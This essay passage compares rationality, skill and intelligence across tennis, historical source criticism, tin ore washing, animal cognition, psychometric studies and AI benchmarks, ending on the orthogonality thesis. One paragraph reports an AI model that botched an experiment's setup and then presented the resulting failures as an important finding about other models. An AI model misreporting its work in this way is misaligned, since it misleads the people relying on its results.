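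If Stanley and Williamson are right, and knowing a fact requires a well-founded belief, then even tennis involves some epistemic rationality. But the player's belief would be about how to return a serve, and she could hold it alongside any number of unfounded ones. Neither side thinks she has to stop and reason before she swings.

### Dreyfus and McDowell on absorbed skill

A tennis player who doesn't reason may still respond to reasons, such as by stepping across because the ball is going wide. The philosopher John McDowell holds that adult human beings respond to reasons *as* reasons. A dog runs from danger, and the danger is a reason to run, but a person can also ask whether it is a good enough reason. McDowell thinks this capacity operates throughout our skilled activity, even when we are too absorbed to reflect.

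Hubert Dreyfus disagreed, according to *Mindedness mindlessness and first person authority*. He held that our bodily skills are not conceptual, rational or even mental, and he called mindedness the enemy of absorbed skill. His best-known example is Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees baseball player who began to throw wildly to first base when he had time to think, but could still make the throw in a hurry. McDowell replied that this shows only the harm of stepping back from what one is doing. That seems right, since a capacity can operate while things go well and still cause trouble when someone attends to it. In *Response to McDowell*, Dreyfus (2007) granted that he had at first misunderstood McDowell by assuming that concepts must be general, but he still denied that concepts pervade everything we do.

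Suppose someone asks the industrialist why she stepped to her right, and she says the serve was going wide. On McDowell's view, she is stating a reason she was already acting on. On Dreyfus's view, she stepped in direct response to the situation and supplied the reason afterwards. The mismatch between what professionals say about their returns and what they do in matches shows that such explanations can be unreliable. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because people can act for a reason and still describe it inaccurately.

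For the comparison with rationality, the range of reasons the tennis player responds to matters more than whether those reasons involve concepts. Even if McDowell is right, her skill at returning serve shows only that she responds well to reasons about the flight of a ball, and is no evidence that she would respond equally well to a falling share price.

### Interpreting a document

In 1440 the scholar Lorenzo Valla argued that the Donation of Constantine, a decree in which the Roman emperor Constantine supposedly gave the pope authority over the western empire in the fourth century, was a forgery. The Latin was wrong for the period, and the text mentioned "satraps" among the officials at Rome, where nobody held that title. No writer of the time recorded the handover, and it was hard to see why an emperor would give away half his empire. Forgery by a later author easily explains all of these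 points, which would each need a separate explanation if the decree were genuine.

Valla was being epistemically rational, and so are historians when they weigh testimony well. Suppose the industrialist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a battle took place at a certain bridge, or odds of 1 to 4. She finds a chronicle that reports the battle and judges that the chronicler was four times as likely to report it if it happened as if it didn't. This multiplies the odds by four, making them even, so the probability rises to 50 per cent. A second report of the same quality from an independent witness would multiply the odds by four again and raise the probability to 80 per cent. But if the second chronicler merely copied the first, the probability should stay at 50 per cent. Few historians calculate like this, but they do check whether one source copied another. If the industrialist counted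 the copy as a second witness, that one mistake would make her both a worse historian and less rational.

Good historical work requires a fair amount of epistemic rationality about the past, because a historian's beliefs guide which archives she visits and which leads she drops. In principle, she needs only the ability to tell what the evidence supports. She could publish that conclusion while privately believing a family legend, as a barrister can argue well for a client she believes is guilty, but this would be hard to keep up throughout a career.

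It needn't carry over to her beliefs about politics or health. In 2017 Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew asked ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates to evaluate websites. One task compared articles on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers judged the academy more reliable, but only about half the historians did. The fact-checkers quickly left each site to see what others said about the organisation. The historians tended to stay and read closely, as they would in an archive.

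Ten historians are a small sample, and the task tested skill with websites more than beliefs about health. But asking who wrote something and why is central to a historian's training, and some of these historians could not answer those questions in an unfamiliar setting.

People also fail to carry over much simpler reasoning from one problem to another. The psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and asked which they should turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, reports that 90 to 95 per cent of people get this wrong, including people trained in logic. But people do well when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement. For example, if beer drinkers must be adults, most people see that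 they should check the beer drinker's age and the child's glass. One explanation is that we are good at catching cheats, and that this skill doesn't readily carry over to other problems with the same logic.

A historian can reasonably leave medical claims to a doctor. But suppose ten newspapers repeat one politician's claim and she counts them as ten independent witnesses. If she accepts the general principle that copies of a claim add no evidence, her beliefs are incoherent. If she has only learned to discount copies in chronicles and has never formed the general principle, she may not be contradicting herself, but she is still more confident in the claim than her evidence justifies.

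### Washing tin ore

Tin comes mainly from cassiterite, a heavy mineral that miners find mixed with lighter rock such as quartz. Producers have to crush the ore and separate the two. Cornish tin dressers used to test samples by vanning. They put crushed ore and water on a broad shovel, then swirled and jerked the shovel so that the heavy grains collected in one place and the lighter ones washed away. An experienced vanner could estimate how rich the whole batch was from the patch of tin ore that remained.

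A beginner can't learn how to jerk the shovel correctly from a manual alone. Hertzberg (2023) points out in *Acting automatically* that following written instructions is also a skill, since someone assembling furniture has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use it. If each such skill required more instructions, nobody could begin. The vanner's skill is therefore much like the tennis returner's, though the vanner has more time.

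A vanner can separate cassiterite from quartz by washing without knowing why the method works, and people produced tin for thousands of years before anyone could have explained it. Cassiterite is about 7 times as dense as water and quartz about 2.65 times. Water supports each grain by the weight of the water it displaces, so under water a grain of cassiterite weighs (7 − 1) ÷ (2.65 − 1), or about 3.6, times as much as a quartz grain of the same size, compared with about 2.6 times in air. Knowing this helps when conditions change. Some Cornish ore also contains wolframite, which is about as dense as cassiterite, so washing can't separate them. Someone who understands why will stop washing and look for another difference between the minerals. Wolframite is weakly magnetic, and mines did eventually remove it with magnets.

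The manager also has to decide how thoroughly to wash the ore. More washing gives a purer product but loses more tin. Suppose a batch contains a tonne of tin, worth £200. Light washing saves 0.8 tonnes of it in two tonnes of concentrate, and thorough washing saves 0.65 tonnes in one. If the smelter charges £10 per tonne of concentrate, light washing earns £160 − £20 = £140 and thorough washing earns £130 − £10 = £120. If the charge is £50, light washing earns £60 and thorough washing earns £80. So this part of the work involves instrumental rationality, at least about money.

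One person needn't have all three abilities. The industrialist could employ a vanner for his touch, a chemist for the theory and a clerk for the sums, but she would still need good judgement about whom to trust.

| Activity | What doing it well requires | What it doesn't require |
|---|---|---|
| Returning a serve | Quick, accurate responses to the ball | Deliberate reasoning |
| Interpreting documents | Judging what the evidence supports | Equal care about health or politics |
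| Vanning a sample | A trained touch | Knowing why it works |
| Managing the washing | Comparing the results of different methods | Sensible goals beyond profit |

### Islands of reason

Animals provide clearer cases of competence that stays within one domain. Hurley argues that an animal can act for reasons of its own in some contexts, which she calls "islands of practical rationality", and be unable to use similar reasons in others. She raises the possibility that a monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C could infer that A dominates C, yet be unable to make the same inference about which of three trees has the most fruit.

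Hurley doesn't count every useful response as acting for a reason. To act for a reason, an animal must be able to combine ends and means flexibly and be capable of making mistakes. Rats meet the first condition when they press a lever for food, because they press less once the lever stops producing any. Their habit of approaching the place where food arrives is less flexible, since they keep doing it even if it prevents the food from coming. A thermostat adjusts its output to reach a target, but Hurley denies that this is enough to make it capable of mistakes.

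Her most striking example is a chimpanzee called Sheba. The psychologist Sarah Boysen let Sheba point at one of two dishes of sweets, then gave the sweets in that dish to another chimpanzee and the rest to Sheba. Sheba kept pointing at the larger pile and getting the smaller one. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals that Sheba already understood, Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller number. When Boysen brought the sweets back, Sheba pointed at the larger pile again.

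Perhaps Sheba understood all along but couldn't resist pointing at the bigger pile. Hurley cites a later experiment as evidence against this, in which chimpanzees chose between a dish of sweets and a numeral. If temptation were the only problem, they should have found real sweets hardest to resist when the alternative was a numeral, but three of the five did as well as they had with two numerals. Hurley doesn't consider this decisive. Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agrees with her that there is a middle ground between fixed habits and full human reasoning, but doubts that everyday psychological concepts are the right ones for describing it.

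### Three sciences and three senses of rationality

Whether such animals are rational also depends on what "rational" means. The biologist Alex Kacelnik distinguishes three senses. The philosophers' and psychologists' sense requires reasoning, while the economists' requires only choices that consistently maximise some quantity. In the biological sense, behaviour is rational if it maximises the survival and spread of the animal's genes in the circumstances in which it evolved. A reed warbler that feeds any open beak in its nest may be rational in this sense even when the beak belongs to a cuckoo. The industrialist's evening research in the archive is rational in the philosophers' sense, but may not help her genes survive or spread.

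Kacelnik stresses how difficult it is to show that an animal has reasoned. One of his examples is Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow that bent a straight wire into a hook in 2002 and used it to lift a bucket of food. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) reports that wild crows of this species also bend their tools, so Betty may have relied more on a natural habit and less on insight than people had assumed. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes the evidence for enhanced abilities beyond tool use in these crows as uncertain.

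The case for reasoning in chimpanzees has become stronger. In the University of St Andrews' *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* (2025), researchers gave chimpanzees evidence that food was in one box, such as a rattle or a glimpse of it, and then evidence about a second box. The animals changed their minds when the new evidence was stronger. In a related experiment, chimpanzees chose a container because it rattled. They switched more often if they were then shown a stone, which could explain the noise, than if they were shown a leaf, which couldn't. A simple preference for rattling containers would not explain that difference. The paper concludes that chimpanzees reflect on conflicting evidence. If so, they are rational in something close to the philosophers' sense, at least when looking for food.

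### Whether many islands make a rational agent

Suppose the industrialist has isolated skills for tennis, history, tin production and a thousand other domains. She could have good reasons for everything she does in each domain and still be incoherent. For example, she might agree to play a tennis final at three on Saturday and also agree to supervise the lighting of a furnace at the tin works at the same time. Each plan is sensible given what she considers when she makes it, and only someone who considers both will notice the clash. Adding more isolated skills would only give her more plans to reconcile.

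The industrialist needs some way to connect her separate skills. Hurley suggests that humans do this through language, since we can state in one context what we learned in another and draw conclusions from both. She also suggests that for some purposes we should treat rationality as a collection of particular capacities rather than a single thing. That works well for comparing species, but less well for deciding whether to rely on the industrialist on Saturday, which depends on whether she connects her plans. A lock-keeper who has only two modest skills but connects them well may be more reliable, and more rational, than an industrialist who has a thousand skills and no way to connect them.

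A general problem-solver needs more than a set of separate skills, however, because she must also cope with unfamiliar domains, where she can only start with what she brings from elsewhere. If the industrialist has learned from chronicles that a copied report adds no new evidence, she may realise when she is new to the tin trade that two tests of the same shovelful are not independent evidence about the whole heap. Applying old lessons to new problems is part of responding well to evidence, so this kind of versatility does involve some rationality. But she may still not apply those lessons to her own settled opinions. She could use the one about copied reports at the works every day and never ask how many of the people who recommend her horoscope got their opinion from each other.

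## Whether good problem-solvers judge and choose rationally

An industrialist who notices when reports at work are copied, but not when her astrologer's admirers repeat one another's reports, has the skill she needs but isn't using it. The psychologist Keith Stanovich built a theory of rationality around this kind of failure. If he is right, some excellent problem-solvers will still judge and choose badly, and psychologists should be able to detect this in test scores.

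### Ability and inclination

Stanovich starts from a common division of mental processes into two types. Type 1 processes, such as recognising a face or braking when a child runs into the road, are fast and automatic and need little attention. Type 2 processes are slow and deliberate and depend on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Automatic answers are usually good enough. When one is wrong, deliberate thought has to block it and work out a better one. Stanovich calls this an override.

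To override a wrong first answer, a person must be able to suppress it while she reasons, and she may need some relevant knowledge, such as a rule of probability. She must also be inclined to question her first thoughts, or she won't notice that the answer needs overriding. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, call such inclinations thinking dispositions. Their examples include collecting information before making up one's mind and matching the strength of an opinion to the strength of the evidence.

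Intelligence tests measure people's ability to think carefully but reveal little about their inclination to do so. The examiner tells everyone to concentrate, and few of the questions have a tempting wrong answer, so even people who are usually hasty think hard during the test. In everyday situations, such as reading a horoscope, nobody tells them to concentrate.

The economist Shane Frederick devised the best-known example of a problem with a tempting wrong answer. Together, a bat and a ball cost $1.10. The bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball, and the task is to work out the ball's price. Many people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Checking the tempting answer takes one addition, so most people who give it seem to lack the inclination to check rather than the ability.

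Suppose the industrialist and the lock-keeper face many problems like this. She stops to think about 40 per cent of them and gets 95 per cent of those right. He stops to think about 90 per cent and gets 80 per cent of those right. If both give the tempting wrong answer whenever they don't stop, she solves 38 per cent of the problems (0.40 × 0.95) and he solves 72 per cent (0.90 × 0.80). On an intelligence test, which makes both stop every time, she would score 95 per cent and he would score 80. Stanovich calls her condition dysrationalia, the failure to think and act rationally despite adequate intelligence.

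The model shows how dysrationalia is possible, but not how common it is. Dysrationalia would be rare if the most able people were also the most inclined to check their first thoughts.

Stanovich and Toplak call rationality "the more encompassing construct", because it requires both the ability and the inclination. That makes intelligence one part of rationality, but it doesn't mean that rational people must be highly intelligent. Overriding an intuitive answer takes only as much ability as the problem requires, and the bat-and-ball problem requires very little.

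Real mistakes don't always fit the model. Valerie Thompson and colleagues found in 2018 that more intelligent people were more likely to get reasoning problems right on instinct, so they had no wrong answer to override. People who do stop to think may still go wrong. In 2023 Andrew Meyer and Frederick reported 59 studies, mostly of the bat-and-ball problem, with more than 72,000 participants. Many participants kept their first answer even when the researchers showed them simple arithmetic that contradicted it, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that someone was merely hasty.

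### Four tests of rationality and 331 people

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested whether intelligence and rationality can be separated in practice. The 331 participants, aged 18 to 35, came from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the rest of Atlanta, and about half had been to college. Over several two-hour sessions, they took ten tests of mental ability. Three involved unfamiliar reasoning problems, such as completing a pattern, and three measured working memory. The other four measured attention control, the ability to keep to a goal despite distractions. In one of these, an asterisk flashed on one side of the screen and participants had to look the other way to catch a letter.

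The participants also took four tests of rationality. In one question on the conjunction test, they read about Linda, who sounds like a feminist, and decided whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People who choose it make the same mistake that exposed the industrialist to a Dutch book.

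In the stereotype test, participants might learn that a group contained 4 men and 996 women, then read a stereotypically male description of a randomly chosen member. The test counted "woman" as the right answer. The card test used ten versions of Peter Wason's problem about which cards to turn over to check a rule.

In the diagnostic test, participants estimated probabilities. In one problem, 1 per cent of people have skin cancer, and a test detects 99.5 per cent of cancers but gives a false alarm for 0.5 per cent of healthy people. Out of 20,000 people, 200 would have cancer and 199 of them would test positive, but so would 99 of the 19,800 healthy people. The chance that someone with a positive result has cancer is therefore 199 in 298, or about 67 per cent.

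| Test | Average result | Reliability | Loading on the rationality factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 2.3 right out of 7 | .69 | .86 |
| Stereotype | 37 per cent right | .46 | .57 |
| Cards | 0.7 right out of 10 | .66 | .33 |
| Diagnostic | Wrong by 41 percentage points | .44 | Left out |

The conjunction and stereotype tests offered two answers to each question. On both tests, the average participant did worse than they would have by guessing at random, so something was pulling people towards the wrong answers.

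Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people rather than chance, so more than half of the variation in the diagnostic scores was noise. Noise makes correlations look weaker than they are. For example, the conjunction test, with a reliability of .69, correlated .39 with Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test with a reliability of .81. Dividing .39 by the square root of .69 × .81 gives .52, an estimate of what the correlation would be if both tests were perfectly reliable.

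Burgoyne and colleagues dealt with noise by estimating a factor for each set of tests, which captures only what the tests in the set have in common. The factors for rationality and general intelligence had a correlation of .54, which means they shared 29 per cent of their variation (.54 squared). When the researchers fixed the correlation at 1, as it would be if both sets of tests measured the same thing, the model fitted the data significantly worse. The rationality tests still had something in common after the researchers removed the influence of general intelligence. That might be rationality, although the researchers acknowledge that it might partly be the tests' similar format.

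Attention control fully explained the link between working memory and rationality, and partly explained the link between performance on unfamiliar reasoning problems and rationality. This fits Stanovich's idea that people have to resist a tempting answer. But attention control is an ability, and the study didn't measure inclinations, so it leaves the most distinctive part of his theory untested.

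The figure of .54 depends on which tests went into it. Burgoyne and colleagues left out the diagnostic test because people who did better on the other rationality tests, and on the intelligence tests, gave answers further from the correct probability. This may be because some of the questions were badly written and didn't state the rate of false alarms. Also, in the cancer problem, someone who guesses 50 per cent misses by only 17 points, while someone who notices the test's accuracy and answers 99.5 per cent misses by almost 33. Leaving the test out was reasonable, but the remaining three tests look more like measures of a single trait than the original four did.

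The factor is also narrow. It explains 74 per cent of the variation in the conjunction scores but only 11 per cent in the card scores, so it mainly reflects how well people reason about probability. Someone who scored highly on it might still have circular preferences and never keep a resolution.

A broader set of rationality tests can correlate more strongly with intelligence. Stanovich and colleagues found a correlation of about .70 between a short test of mental ability and the total score on their Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a battery of 20 rationality tests. Individual rationality tasks often correlate only .20 to .35 with intelligence, but adding up the scores cancels much of what is peculiar to each task. For example, if each of 20 tasks had a correlation of .30 with intelligence and .24 with each of the others, their total would have a correlation of .57 with intelligence.

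### Distinct in theory and redundant in practice

Other researchers have found a much smaller difference between intelligence and rationality. In *General mental ability and decision-making competence* (2019), Nikki Blacksmith and colleagues compared g, the general factor in mental tests, with decision-making competence. Psychologists measure this competence with six tasks, such as making the same choice however it is worded, knowing how confident to be, and ignoring money already lost. They conclude that g and decision-making competence are distinct in theory but "empirically redundant". An employer who already had a good measure of an applicant's g would learn little from the applicant's decision-making score.

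There is evidence that the employer would learn something. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, who developed the six tasks, found a correlation of .61 between people's scores on them and their scores on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test. People who scored low on the tasks also reported more bad outcomes in their lives, even after the researchers allowed for intelligence. But Raven's matrices are only one imperfect measure of intelligence, so the task scores may have partly reflected intelligence that the matrices missed.

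Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. In one of the six tasks, people apply stated rules to a table of products, for example by choosing the cheapest player with good sound quality. This is close to an ordinary intelligence test, because people are told exactly what to do and no wrong answer is especially tempting. The more a battery relies on tasks like this, the less it can reveal about people who could reason well but don't bother.

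In a 2021 study in *Neuron*, Michael Moutoussis and colleagues took 32 measures of decision-making from 830 people aged 14 to 24. They found a common factor, which they called decision acuity, and reported that it was distinct from IQ. It was lower in people who had unusual patterns of thought and in those who functioned poorly socially. In brain scans taken at rest, decision acuity and IQ were associated with different patterns of connection. Decision acuity was also fairly stable over 18 months.

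The brain scans are useful because they don't share a format with either set of tests. But decision acuity is whatever 32 measures from a set of computer tasks have in common, and someone could score highly on those measures while holding beliefs about politics or medicine that no evidence supports. The scans therefore don't show that decision acuity is rationality.

Nikola Erceg and colleagues (2022) found only a weak common factor in people's performance on bias tasks, and skill with numbers and open-minded thinking explained most of that factor. If this is right, rationality as these tests measure it may be less a single ability than a mixture of numerical skill and a habit of taking other views seriously.

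### Open-mindedness and one's own side

Psychologists usually measure that habit with a questionnaire in which people rate their agreement with statements such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs." Stanovich and Toplak report that scores for actively open-minded thinking predict performance on many bias tasks, often even among people of equal mental ability. High scorers also tend to be less superstitious, with correlations as strong as −.59 in one online sample.

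This supports Stanovich's view that inclination matters as well as ability, but the effect can be small. In a 2008 study by Richard West and colleagues, thinking dispositions explained only another 3 per cent of the differences in rationality once the researchers accounted for scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. The true effect may be larger, since people rated their own dispositions and aren't always good judges of their habits.

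The wording of the questionnaire also affects who looks open-minded. Some researchers had found correlations of around −.60 or −.70 between open-mindedness and religiosity. Stanovich and Toplak suspected that the word "belief" was responsible. When asked whether people should revise their beliefs, a secular person may think of a preference between supermarkets, while a religious person may think of God. When researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation with religious belief shrank from −.42 to −.20. Stanovich and Toplak admit they overlooked the problem for years, perhaps because everyone who wrote the questions was secular.

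These scores don't predict who avoids myside bias, even though avoiding it is close to the definition of open-mindedness. Intelligence doesn't predict it either. In one experiment, Stanovich and West told some American students about a German car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it. Other students were told that the dangerous car was an American Ford, and only about 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. The more intelligent students were as biased as the others.

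Studies may find no correlation between myside bias and intelligence because they measure myside bias badly. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies of individual differences in 41 biases. The studies measured myside bias only with single questions, so it is impossible to check how reliable the scores are. But noise alone probably can't explain the missing correlation. Even if only a fifth of the variation in myside scores were real, a true correlation of .50 would still appear as about .22, which a study of a few hundred people would normally detect.

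Some myside bias may also be reasonable. If the industrialist has good evidence that her furnace is safe and reads one report that it isn't, she should examine that report more critically than one that agrees with what she already knows. She makes a mistake if her confidence comes from owning the furnace. An experimenter who sees only that she judged the unfavorable report more harshly can't easily tell where her confidence came from.

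### Disputed standards

All of these tests depend on the researchers knowing which answers are rational. The most reliable test in Berthet and de Gardelle's inventory (.97) measures how strongly people prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. Someone might choose £50 today over £60 next year because of weak will, but also because they have rent to pay or don't trust the experimenter. The test can measure this preference almost perfectly without showing that it is irrational. Berthet and de Gardelle left out two biases related to risk because they considered them preferences rather than failures of rationality, and they acknowledge that there is no objective criterion for what counts as a bias.

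Gerd Gigerenzer has criticised even the question about Linda, arguing that "likely" and "probable" can mean plausible in everyday English, and that a feminist bank teller makes a more plausible story. When Klaus Fiedler asked in 1988 how many out of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers, the share of people who made the mistake fell from 91 to 22 per cent. But when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who invented the problem, asked people which statement they would rather bet on, more than half still chose the feminist bank teller. That bet has a lower chance of winning the same prize, whatever one means by "probable". So wording explains many of the mistakes, but not all.

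Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater have also defended the popular answer to Wason's card problem, which is to turn over the card that could confirm the rule and ignore the one that could refute it. In daily life that can be a good way to learn. If you wonder whether oysters are making people ill, asking the few who are ill what they ate is quicker than asking everyone who is well.

The stereotype test is weaker still. Burgoyne and colleagues discuss a question about Kurt, a single man who works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits. For each person in his group who lives in a condo, about 332 live in a farmhouse, so the test counts "farmhouse" as correct. But if the description is 300 times as likely to fit someone in a condo as someone in a farmhouse, the two answers are almost equally probable. Burgoyne and colleagues suggest likelihoods of 30 per cent and 0.01 per cent, which would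 make it 3,000 times as likely. A condo would then be about nine times as probable as a farmhouse, and the test would mark the better answer wrong.

Stanovich and West have used intelligence to defend the usual standards of rationality. They argue that if better reasoners tend to give the textbook answer, that is some evidence that the textbook is right. This is a sensible way to choose between two proposed standards when nothing else can settle the matter, but it can't also help to show that intelligent people are rational. If researchers keep only the tests on which intelligent people do well, they will find a positive correlation whatever the truth is. Burgoyne and colleagues had an independent reason for dropping the diagnostic test, since it disagreed with the other rationality tests as well. Still, researchers who use correlations to choose tests should be careful about what else they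 conclude from those correlations.

The conjunction rule is justified by an argument about coherence, so it doesn't need support from evidence that clever people follow it. No equally strong argument supports rules about patience and risk. A correlation between intelligence and avoiding the conjunction mistake is therefore better evidence about rationality than one between intelligence and patience.

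### Two towns

Suppose a town teaches probability only to the children with the highest intelligence scores. As adults, the people who do best on intelligence tests will also be the ones who answer the questions about Linda correctly, and you might be able to predict one score almost perfectly from the other. If a neighbouring town chooses the children by lottery, the correlation there will be much weaker. The difference comes from the schooling, since "intelligent" and "rational" mean the same thing in both towns.

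The redundancy that Blacksmith and colleagues found and the correlation of .54 that Burgoyne and colleagues found also describe how particular people did on particular tests, and they help predict how similar people will do. The training studies by Carey Morewedge and colleagues are better evidence that intelligence and rationality can vary separately, because the training changed how rationally people judged.

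### Tests of AI models

AI models learn very differently from people, but they also have a general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treated 19 models like people taking a set of mental tests, using five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. A single number for each model captured 90 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with the 40 to 60 per cent that psychologists usually find in people. An earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac put the figure at about 66 per cent.

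Progress over time explains some of this. Suppose three generations of models take two tests, and the average scores on both are 20, 50 and 80. Each generation has four models, one for each combination of scoring 5 points above or below the generation's average on the two tests. Within a generation, a model's score on one test then doesn't help predict its score on the other. But across all twelve models the correlation between the tests is .96, only because later models are better at both.

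Krakauer recognises that this inflates his figures, and that developers also inflate them by training their models on similar text and aiming for high scores on well-known benchmarks. When he divided the models by period, the general factor on four benchmarks explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those from September 2024 onwards, after models that reason at length had arrived. He suggests that models were becoming more specialised, but the later figure comes from just four models.

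None of the five benchmarks tests for bias or incoherence, so a general factor among them is no evidence that able models are rational. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) warns that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Treating those results as measures of rationality would be even less justified.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, tried to test rationality directly, in six areas from psychology to game theory. The models they tested were of GPT-4o's generation or older, so the scores are out of date, but the design shows how much the word "rationality" can cover. Some of the questions are bias problems like the ones psychologists give to people, and on most of these the more advanced models did better than humans. But Zhou and colleagues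 point out that models may have seen such problems in training. The bat-and-ball problem, for example, must be among the most widely discussed sums on the internet, so a model that gets it right might be remembering the answer.

Other parts of the benchmark are questionnaires in which models describe themselves. All the models rated themselves as more rational decision-makers than people rate themselves. Most also rated themselves as avoidant, dependent and spontaneous, which doesn't fit well with careful reasoning. A person who says she enjoys hard thinking can draw on a lifetime of her own behaviour, even if she remembers it selectively. It is much less clear what a model's answer is based on, so these scores may reflect how the model writes more than how it reasons.

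In the game theory section, models play against copies of themselves and score well if they choose what perfectly rational players would choose against one another. One game is the beauty contest. In its usual form, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players who expected one another to be perfectly rational would all pick 0. But if nine opponents pick 30 and a player picks 0, the average is 27 and the target is 18, so she loses because 30 is closer. If she picks 20 instead, the average is 29, the target is about 19.3, and she wins. If choices were scored by their closeness to 0, her winning choice would be rated less rational than her losing one.

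The benchmark also counts it as rational to betray the other player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Betrayal is the right choice for players who care only about their own payoffs, but a player who also cares about the other person could cooperate without any mistake in reasoning. This score therefore partly measures a model's preferences or learned behavior.

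*Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a model's reasoning entrenches its opinions. The test needs no answer key, so it works even on questions to which nobody knows the answer. If your beliefs are coherent, you can't expect evidence to move your opinion in a particular direction. If you are 60 per cent confident of something and expect to be 70 per cent confident after thinking about it, you should be 70 per cent confident already. But you could expect an even chance of rising to 80 or falling to 40, because those average 60. So if a model's confidence regularly rises on questions where it started out leaning towards yes, and falls where it leaned towards no, its reasoning is entrenching its opinions. The paper reports that this pattern, which resembles myside bias, is widespread among language models.

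Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on work that its staff do, such as designing charts and planning research. Staff grade the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. On every task, the work would still have needed revision or been unacceptable if an employee had submitted it.

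One of the mistakes was a failure of judgement as well as skill. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the other models' abilities. A fault in the set-up explained the evidence at least as well, and a careful researcher would have ruled that out first. Stanovich's theory describes this kind of error, in which someone accepts the first explanation that comes to mind. But this is only one case, and it doesn't show whether the model could have found the fault if someone had told it to look.

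In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported that six models, including the two that led Epoch's overall index of ability, still fell short of the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, a large gap in practical work between models with almost the same score on the index. Lee's earlier *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* showed a smaller mismatch of the same kind. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

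Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This could be vanity or myside bias, as it would seem to be in a person, or the model could be unable to tell clutter from useful detail. In that case, it would make the same mistake when judging charts as when producing them, without any bias towards itself. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the model to compare the human chart with a different model's chart that is as cluttered as its own. It would have poor taste in charts, which is a gap in its abilities, if it still preferred the cluttered one, and it would be biased if it preferred clutter only in its own work.

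## Whether general reasoning extends to the choice of goals

Epoch's staff had decided that a chart was worth making before they asked a model to make it. But people also reason about whether a goal is worth having, and one might expect a very good reasoner to do this very well. That expectation leads to an argument from breadth:

1. A general intelligence reasons well in every domain.
2. What is worth pursuing is a domain.
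3. So a general intelligence reasons well about what is worth pursuing.
4. Anyone who reasons well about what is worth pursuing gives up worthless goals.
5. So a general intelligence gives up worthless goals.

Suppose the industrialist's only final goal were to own as much tin as possible. She fills barns with ingots she will never use. She plays tennis only to stay fit enough to collect more, and studies history only to locate old mines. If the argument is sound, she can't be as good a reasoner as she seems, because a good enough reasoner would see that collecting tin is not worth devoting a life to.

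The argument conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that a highly intelligent agent can have almost any final goal. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything into them, including people. Much of the debate is therefore about machines, though the premises apply equally to the tin collector.

### Possible exceptions and likely ones

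The first premise allows no exceptions, but by Bostrom's definition, even a superintelligence only has to outdo people in "virtually all domains of interest". The choice of goals might be an exception.

Those who think general reasoning extends to the choice of goals can ask why goals would be an exception. The blogger Omnizoid, in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), treats instrumental rationality as a subset of general rationality. On this view, expecting a machine to be rational only about means is like expecting it to reason well about everything except black holes. We can imagine a brilliant being who is wrong only about evolution, but we wouldn't predict one.

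This reply turns the argument into a claim about what is likely. Brendan Mooney commented on the essay that the real issue is probability, not possibility, and Omnizoid agreed. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people who worry about AI for defending the claim that a clever machine could have terrible goals and then relying on the claim that it probably would.

The claim about possibility is fairly secure. Armstrong supports it with AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, which works with any goal it is given. Nobody could build AIXI, but Armstrong notes that it has computable variants that also work with any goal. Müller and Cannon observe that nothing in AIXI's design lets it revise its goal. One could deny for that reason that AIXI is a general intelligence, but that would make the ability to revise goals part of the definition of general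 intelligence, and the argument from breadth would not be needed to show that general intelligence includes it.

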